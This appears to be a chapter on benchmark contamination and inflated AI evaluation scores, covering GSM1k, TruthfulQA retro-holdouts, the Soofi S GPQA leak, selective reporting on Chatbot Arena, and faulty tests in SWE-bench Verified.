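Developers commonly delete training text that shares too many n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, with a benchmark. For example, a filter might remove every document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test problem. It would catch a pasted copy of James's problem but miss the version about Julia, and it would also miss a German translation, which shares almost no words with the original. A stricter filter would catch more rewrites, but it would also delete harmless text, because many arithmetic problems use the same phrases.

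Outsiders usually cannot run even this search, because most developers keep their training data secret. They can search public collections of web text instead. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists contamination rates for many benchmarks in eight such collections. For SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the rate ranges from 1.5% to 40.1%, and for the science test OpenbookQA from 10.8% to 30.2%. For WinoGrande, a test of common sense, it is 0.0% in all eight, though even a rate of zero rules out only close copies. The rates vary so much that a developer who knows only that a model learned from "web text" knows little about its exposure to a given benchmark.

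Searching by meaning catches more. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks for AI agents against 3,251 test items, including GSM8K's. The check combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of whether two tasks have the same content. There are about five million possible pairs, which a computer can manage. Comparing every test item with trillions of tokens in the same detail would take far more computation. The check also covers only the new tasks, and the underlying model may already have been trained on web text containing the test items.

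Some benchmark makers add a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every file. Developers can then delete any document that contains the code, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete it. This works only if the code stays with the questions and the developer chooses to filter for it. Someone who pastes a problem into a forum will probably leave the code out, and a paraphrase or translation normally loses it too. The completion test is also inconclusive, because a model may have learned the code from a page about the benchmark that contains no questions, or may have seen every question without the code.

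### GSM1k: 1,205 new problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new test modelled on GSM8K, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. This approach did not require searching anybody's training data.

The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data to AI developers. They spent about $180,000 on annotators in the United States, who were not allowed to use language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of solution steps and wrote a new problem with that many steps. Other annotators then solved the new problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's,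 so the team dropped another 170 problems to correct for this.

Three comparisons suggested that the remaining 1,205 problems were about as hard as the originals. When annotators had to find the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier. Finally, two models trained on text from before GSM8K's release each did about as well on the new set as on the old one. The last comparison is weak evidence because one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

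The table gives some of the final results. A positive drop means the model did worse on the new problems. The last column comes from a second run, in which the researchers worded the prompt differently and used worked examples from outside GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop in points, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
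| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Sampling error can produce a gap of about four points for a model near 50% accuracy, and about two for a model near 90%. Of the 63 models, 17 dropped by more than chance would plausibly explain, and two gained by more than that. Chance alone would produce one or two of each. Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same tendency less strongly.

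The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The developers of these models may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. The researchers favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

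Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

The results for single models depend on the prompt, so they are less reliable than the pattern across model families. DeepSeekMath 7B RL solved only 19% of GSM8K with the standard prompt and did three points better on the new problems. With the second prompt, it solved 76% and did 6.4 points worse on the new problems. The difference between the April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and its rivals also appears only with the second prompt.

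### Signs of memorisation

A drop on new problems does not reveal its cause. To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test set. Their measure for one problem is

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the x's are the tokens of the problem, p is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it, and c is the number of characters. Models usually give higher probabilities to text they have trained on.

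Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability also tended to show larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The abstract reports this number as r², but the analysis reports it as the correlation itself, which would account for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. Memorisation therefore seems to explain part of the drops, but probably not most of them.

Some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models assigned GSM8K a very high probability, and their developers had reported a few of its problems in the training data, yet the models' scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the right reasoning for GSM8K from these scores without being trained on the problems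 themselves. Developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or kept whichever checkpoint scored best on GSM8K, which is the same tuning on the test set that Fregonara and colleagues studied.

Later findings on other benchmarks are less reassuring about the strongest models. Within months of the GSM1k study, a test of truthfulness showed large gaps for GPT-4. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that a coding benchmark had leaked into training data.

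### Retrospective holdouts

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set stricter conditions for a replacement test. They call it a retro-holdout, meaning a set of questions written after a benchmark's release that could pass for a part its makers had held back. A model's benchmark inflation is then

inflation = accuracy on the public benchmark − accuracy on the retro-holdout.

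They applied the idea to TruthfulQA, a benchmark on false beliefs that many people hold, and wrote new questions for its "misconceptions" category. A new set had to pass four tests:

- Models trained before TruthfulQA's release must do about equally well on both sets.
- A language model fine-tuned to tell old questions from new ones must do no better than chance.
- The questions must be about as similar to one another in meaning as the old ones are.
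- People who see two old questions and one new one must be unable to pick out the new one.

The final set passed all four tests. The fine-tuned model was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people identified the new question 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models and found scores inflated by up to 16 points. GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points lower on the new questions, GPT-4 11.1 and Mistral 7B 8.5. GPT-4 had shown no drop on GSM1k. A likely reason for the difference is that a model with good arithmetic can work out an unfamiliar problem, whereas knowing the truth about one misconception helps little with another.

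The two sets may still differ in difficulty even though they passed the tests. Of the three older models used to compare difficulty, two gave results with uncertainties of 7.4 and 8.0 points, so a real difference of several points could have gone unnoticed. Such a difference would matter more for Mistral's 8.5-point gap than for the largest gaps. The researchers also revised their questions repeatedly to make the two sets harder to tell apart. This is a form of adaptive reuse, because after many revisions a set may pass partly by luck.

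An earlier study hid one wrong answer in each TruthfulQA question and asked models to restore it. Mistral 7B reproduced the exact words 15% of the time, GPT-4 12% and ChatGPT 10%, so the models with more inflated scores recalled the exact words less often. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support using exact recall to measure score inflation. Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers will game evaluations without oversight. Their data show that many public scores were too high, but this can happen without any intention to cheat.

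A retro-holdout is also useful only for a limited time. Parts of the new set began appearing online in January 2024, so it is reliable only for models whose training data end before then. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private for this reason. They promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Another option is to generate new problems by changing the numbers in templates. Zhang and colleagues point out that this never reuses a question but covers only a small part of the possible problems.

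### Practice without leaked questions

New questions, such as those in GSM1k, can reveal contamination because leaked answers do not help with them. They cannot reveal practice on similar problems, which raises scores on old and new questions alike. A model trained on half a million school arithmetic problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, and the gap between its scores may be zero. Its higher score is accurate if the benchmark is meant to measure school arithmetic. But if people read the score as a measure of general reasoning, a model with less practice may look worse at reasoning than it is.

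In a 2024 paper, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this *training on the test task*. They compared more than 50 open models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU and GSM8K. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and more than 15 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same large set of practice questions for each benchmark, the newer models' lead essentially disappeared.

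A second experiment suggested that the newer models' lead depended on the question format. On two other benchmarks, they had no clear lead in the usual format, which compares the probabilities a model gives to possible endings of a text. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered answers, as in MMLU, the newer models moved ahead. The models' knowledge of the subject was the same in both versions, so the lead probably came from familiarity with this kind of test.

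Suppose model A scores 60% on GSM8K after extensive training on similar problems, and model B scores 45% without any. Both then train on the same 100,000 word problems, and A rises to 66% and B to 68%. B was the better starting point for further training, although it was 15 points behind on the leaderboard. A's original lead still matters to a customer who wants to use the models as they are.

The method requires access to each model's parameters, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models. It also does not remove contamination. If A had memorised the test answers, it would still have them memorised after the extra training.

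### GPQA questions labelled "train"

In July 2026, a German research consortium showed how easily legitimate practice can turn into contamination. Its paper, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026), describes Soofi S, an open model trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Late in training, the developers added QA-base, a dataset of paraphrased questions from the training sets of 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. It made up about 0.05% of that stage's data pool. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues note that the developers of two other open models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, had used similar material.

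QA-base included paraphrases of test questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, even though it should have contained no test questions. The paraphrases were in English and machine-translated German, and some came from the much-cited Diamond subset. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) traces the mistake to a label. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, GPQA has no separate training set, and all its test questions carry the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it took the test questions.

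To prevent leaks, *GPQA* requires anyone who downloads it to agree not to reveal its examples online in plain text or images. That condition cannot stop a developer from training on the questions by accident.

Nobody noticed during training that the data for Soofi S included GPQA questions. The model's GPQA score rose steadily from 32.3 to 43.4, much as its scores on other tests did. On the 198 Diamond questions, that rise would mean 86 right answers instead of 64. At launch, the consortium reported that Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Nemotron 3 Nano, and credited its own mix of training data. The two models share an architecture, which was meant to isolate the effect of the data. Because the data included GPQA questions, the consortium would have to repeat the later stages of training without them to find out how much of the gain was real.

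Outsiders found the questions in the published training data soon after the release. According to The Decoder, the consortium then took these steps:

- It documented the incident in a revised report and removed GPQA from the results of all 16 models in its comparison. The ranking stayed the same.
- It audited the rest of QA-base and found the same fault with three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, none of which it had used to evaluate Soofi S.
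- It began to compare its training data automatically with all test questions instead of relying on labels.

Ellamind, a company in the consortium, also tested the model on private questions and reported that the tests confirmed the results. In August 2026, Soofi-Project's *Soofi S Base*, the model card for the beta version, did not mention the incident.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, one of the project's members, argued that the discovery showed the value of openness. He has a point, because outsiders could not have found the same mistake in a model whose developers publish only the total number of training tokens. But the inflated score still appeared in the launch results. The new automatic check will catch a similar mistake only if it can recognise paraphrases and translations, since QA-base contained no exact copies for a simple text search to find.

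The overall ranking plausibly did not depend on GPQA. In an average of 20 benchmarks, for example, ten extra points on one test raise the average by only half a point. In the revised results, Soofi S is 1.5 points ahead of Olmo 3 32B in English and 5.9 ahead of the next fully open model in German.

Removing GPQA does not correct for the practice on the other benchmarks, which was deliberate and which rival developers did to different degrees. This could have affected the coding results. Soofi S beat the next-best fully open model by 10.8 points on HumanEval and 7.4 on MBPP, two widely used tests of short programs. On LBPP, which Droste and colleagues describe as a contamination-aware test, it scored 31.0 and Olmo 3 32B scored 32.1. LBPP may differ from the other two tests in ways unrelated to practice. Fine-tuning both models on the same programming problems before testing them would help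 show whether practice explains the difference in results. Both models are open, so anyone with enough computing power could try this once the consortium releases the final version of Soofi S.

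## Chatbot Arena: private testing and choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena, a website two UC Berkeley researchers founded in 2023, gets new questions from its visitors every day for free, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to pay people to write new problems for GSM1k. Visitors also judge the answers, which means the site has no fixed test set or answer key that could leak. Its leaderboard looked much harder to game than GSM8K as a result, and it became the best-known ranking of language models.

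New questions do not prevent selective reporting, where a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. In 2025 it emerged that large developers had privately tested many versions on Chatbot Arena before choosing one to release.

### Ratings from votes on anonymous pairs

A visitor types a question, two models answer it without showing their names, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate players from the results of their matches. It gives each model i a strength π_i and assumes that

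P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. Leaving ties aside, a model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their battles, and one 20 points ahead should win about 53%.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. It also assumes that each model's battles are an unbiased sample of its performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, argues that selective reporting breaks this assumption, because the public sees only the good scores.

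### Llama 4 Maverick's second place

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The post attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

After users complained, the site's operator, a company then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

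The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta's experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The experimental version fell from second to fifth place under style control, which adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting. LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

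The fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had almost the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th on a combined index of benchmarks, out of the 101 models the organisation was tracking when it was released. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but both are well below second.

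Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality on early faults in the services running the model. The denial may well be true, since the high Arena score did not require leaked questions. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

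Meta eventually admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores, Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. By then Meta had reorganised its AI research. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new AI unit.

### Twenty-seven private variants

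Singh and colleagues published their audit at the end of April 2025. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were testing privately, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and noted how the anonymous models answered questions about their identity.

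They found 27 private models from Meta, all in the month before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta was testing another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that process images, for a total of 43. The small company Reka had one private model, and no university laboratory had any. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, LMArena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release and said it had done the same for many other developers. Meta therefore did not need extra accounts like those Baidu's team had used on ImageNet's server.

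The researchers suspect that the practice was older, because the top-ranked model sometimes changed faster than anyone could develop a new one. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took first place a day later. This is only indirect evidence, since Google might have had two finished models ready.

Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. Others work at universities and a non-profit institute. Cohere's stake is a reason to be cautious about the paper's claims of unfair treatment, but anyone can check the arithmetic of choosing the best score.

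### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating. Picking the highest brings a gain from luck, as it could have for Baidu's team. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings is on average 2.0 standard errors, or 20 points, above the truth. Those 20 points would raise the model's predicted share of wins against an equally good rival from 50% to about 53%, enough to gain several places where scores are close.

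The standard error depends on the number of votes. In n battles between evenly matched models, the share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and near 50% each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points. The standard error of the rating is therefore

σ ≈ 347/√n,

ignoring ties and any uncertainty about the opponents. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. The table shows how much the best of several equal variants would be overrated on average:

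| Votes per variant | Standard error in points | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 10.0 | 8 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 12,000 | 3.2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Four times as many votes halve the gain, while adding variants increases it only slowly.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But a developer who is allowed to publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from that noise.

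The published margin of error does not account for developers choosing which score to publish. A 95% margin of 20 points is right for one model tested once. With 27 equally good variants, the chance that at least one is overrated by more than 20 points is about 50%. Correcting for this with the union bound would widen the margin to about 31 points, but readers would need to know that there were 27 variants. Arena's *Ranking method* describes a newer display that gives each model the best and worst rank consistent with the margins of error. This makes close scores easier to interpret, but Arena still calculates the margins as if each published model were the only one its developer tested.

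LMArena estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. The table gives 14 for the same case, and allowing for ties would narrow the gap. LMArena also argued that the bias soon disappears, because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. Suppose the best of 27 variants was overrated by 16 points after 2,000 private votes. If the site pools those votes with 2,000 new ones, the expected error falls to 8 points, and it keeps falling as more votes arrive.

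However, a developer gains most from a high score on launch day. Meta put its score of 1417 near the top of its announcement, and few readers of such announcements will check the corrected score a month later.

### Variants that differ in style

When a developer tests 27 models, the models usually differ. One may write longer answers, another may use more bullet points, and a third may be better at mathematics. These differences increase the gain from choosing the best model, and collecting more votes does not remove that gain.

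Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings and σ the standard error of measurement. If both follow normal distributions, the highest of 27 measured ratings is on average 2.0·√(τ² + σ²) points above the average variant. A fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is luck, and the rest is a real advantage with the Arena's voters. With σ = 10 the figures are:

| True spread between variants, in points | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real advantage with voters | Luck |
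|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 30 | 63 | 57 | 6 |

As the variants become more different, luck contributes less but the total gain increases. New votes would remove only the last column.

Much of the dispute over the size of the effect comes from assumptions about this spread. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1200. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena replied that the numbers came from an arbitrary choice of variance and had nothing to do with its site. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would need a total spread of about 27 points, so with a standard error of 10, the variants would have to differ in true rating by about 25. That is possible for models with different styles but far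 too much for near-copies.

The only direct measurement comes from Singh and colleagues, who tested only two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each a serious candidate for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point difference has a standard error of about 17, based on the published margins of error, so the true difference could be anything from a few points to about 70.

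LMArena considers it legitimate for a model to score higher because voters really prefer it. The Decoder quotes its argument that if testing helps developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure which answers voters prefer. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers might want the variant that wins most votes. But the score misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of general ability, because voters may reward length and a friendly tone without checking whether the answer is right.

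Meta went further with Maverick than choosing a popular variant, because it did not release the version that earned the score of 1417. Even a million votes would not have made that score apply to the model customers could download.

### Who receives the visitors' questions

Private testing also gives developers data. When a company serves its model through its own interface, it receives every question visitors ask that model. Cohere collected 5.9% of the site's questions when it had one variant there and 19.4% when it had three. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could usually request only 20% of the data from its model's battles.

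Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the site's battles and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so most of this disagreement is about definitions.

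Some models also appeared much more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while a Reka model took part in at most 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This policy gives the leading companies more data that can help them stay ahead, even if nobody intends to favour them.

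Chatbot Arena's questions repeat more than its design suggests. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates of others from the same month, and 7.3% of the December questions appeared again word for word in January. The mix of topics is also unusual. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A developer who has one month's questions therefore has a good idea of what visitors will ask the next month, although there are no official answers to memorise.

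To see how much such data could help, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each copy received the same amount of training, but with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that LMArena selected from the site, and used GPT-4o to choose the better answer. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU.

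| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by an AI, not by human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation was measured on models trained in other ways, and it might be lower for models trained to do well on this kind of question.

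The experiment does not show whether the gain is benchmark gaming. Training on real visitors' questions may also make a chatbot more useful to people who ask similar things, and a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects would not measure that. A better check would be to have people who do not use the Arena vote on answers to questions from their own work. But the result makes it likely that companies with more Arena data can rise in the ranking for reasons unrelated to their general skill in building models.

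LMArena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement. Retiring models can affect the rankings because the questions change over time. The share in languages other than English, for instance, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If the site retires a model that is good at Russian before many Russian speakers arrive, the model's score won't reflect that skill. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through also changed the ranking of the others.

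### What the operators changed

LMArena denied having a secret policy. It said it had published its rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models, and that every developer could test models under them. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count only four for Cohere, but they leave out the leaderboard for image models.

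In its first reply, LMArena also stressed that it published a score only for the model a developer finally released. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that this did not address developers who test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. He wanted a footnote for each leading model that gave the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores.

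The company did change some of its methods. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that on July 14 the site began filtering repeated questions more strictly, which removed about 10% of votes. On July 23 it began to give less weight to battles between models that appear often. This corrects for unequal exposure, but models no longer on the site still get no votes on new kinds of questions. Since September 18, the site has marked the score of any anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release.

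Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current policy, also deals with the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the right model. The policy meets the audit's five recommendations only in part:

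| Recommendation of Singh and colleagues | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score and allow no retractions | Developers receive the results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, within the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of commercial and open models | Arena may retire models for several stated reasons, without quotas |
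| Show models where the ranking is most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Developers can therefore report scores selectively only before release, when they also have the most variants to choose from.

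Arena could remove the luck without banning private tests. If it discarded votes from before a model's release and ranked the model only on later ones, the earlier votes would serve as a validation set and the later ones as a test set, much like the public and private parts of a Kaggle contest. The "preliminary" label is a step in this direction, but the policy does not say that the early votes stop counting. Even if they did, a developer could still benefit from choosing the variant whose style voters like best, because the later votes would come from the same kind of visitor.

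Arena now has a commercial interest in these rules. The company, then called LMArena, raised $100 million in May 2025, a few weeks after the audit appeared, and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the company's value at $3.1 billion in October.

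AI laboratories are among the customers for the paid service. Analysts at Sacra say customers pay by the number of battles, votes and questions in their evaluations, so Arena earns more when developers test more. A limit of three variants could reduce this income if developers use the paid service for their private tests. A rule that every score must be public might lead some developers to test elsewhere.

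## SWE-bench: contamination and faulty tests in a commercial standard

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2023, looks more objective than Chatbot Arena, where scores depend on what voters like. A model has to repair a real program, and automated tests check the repair. Developers soon used the score to sell their models. But many of the tests require details that the task never mentions, and a model may know those details if it has trained on public text about the original repair.

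### From a bug report to a test question

Programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, report a fault or ask for a feature by opening an issue. Somebody then submits a change to the code, known as a pull request, which usually includes new tests. SWE-bench's makers collected 2,294 issues that programmers had already resolved in this way, all from 12 open-source projects written in the language Python. A model takes the benchmark in four steps:

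1. It receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests or the original fix.
3. A computer runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, to check that the model has resolved the issue.
4. The computer also runs tests that passed both before and after the original fix, to check that the model has not broken anything else.

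The model gets credit only if every test passes, but the programmers who wrote the tests were checking their own fix and had no reason to allow for other correct ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue describes how the library ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires the program to show a warning about this setting with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model does not see.

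OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to help remove such tasks. Three developers reviewed each of the 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if even one of them found a serious fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, chose 500 of the rest, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

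OpenAI published the reviewers' labels for all 1,699 tasks. It also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the material, because the projects were public.

### Half a problem's difference

The industry ignored SWE-bench at first and adopted it as a standard after the launch of Devin, a coding agent, according to an interview with one of the benchmark's creators in Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the Verified score then became a regular part of launch posts, sales presentations and executive briefings. OpenAI and Anthropic placed it beside their other headline results, and the trade press treated it as proof that a model was ready for business use. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that benchmark scores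 had become a routine part of choosing a model.

The differences developers advertised were often tiny. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* jokes about the "very very minor bumps" at each launch and notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points below Opus 4.5, which is half a problem out of 500. The 95% margin of error for a single model scoring near 80% is about 3.5 points.

Developers did not always run the same test either. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Developers commonly left out problems that did not run reliably on their machines. A model that scored 75% on 477 problems could score between about 72% and 76% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved.

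The harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model, can matter far more. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, OpenAI found that GPT-4's published scores ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a later one. A buyer who compares two companies' launch figures is therefore comparing their harnesses as well as their models.

### The audit of February 2026

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best Verified score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

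The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, or about 82:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over an unstated detail. For one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests can even start.
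- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One original pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gives 59.4% as the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark. That figure applies only to the problems OpenAI had picked out because o3 often failed them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

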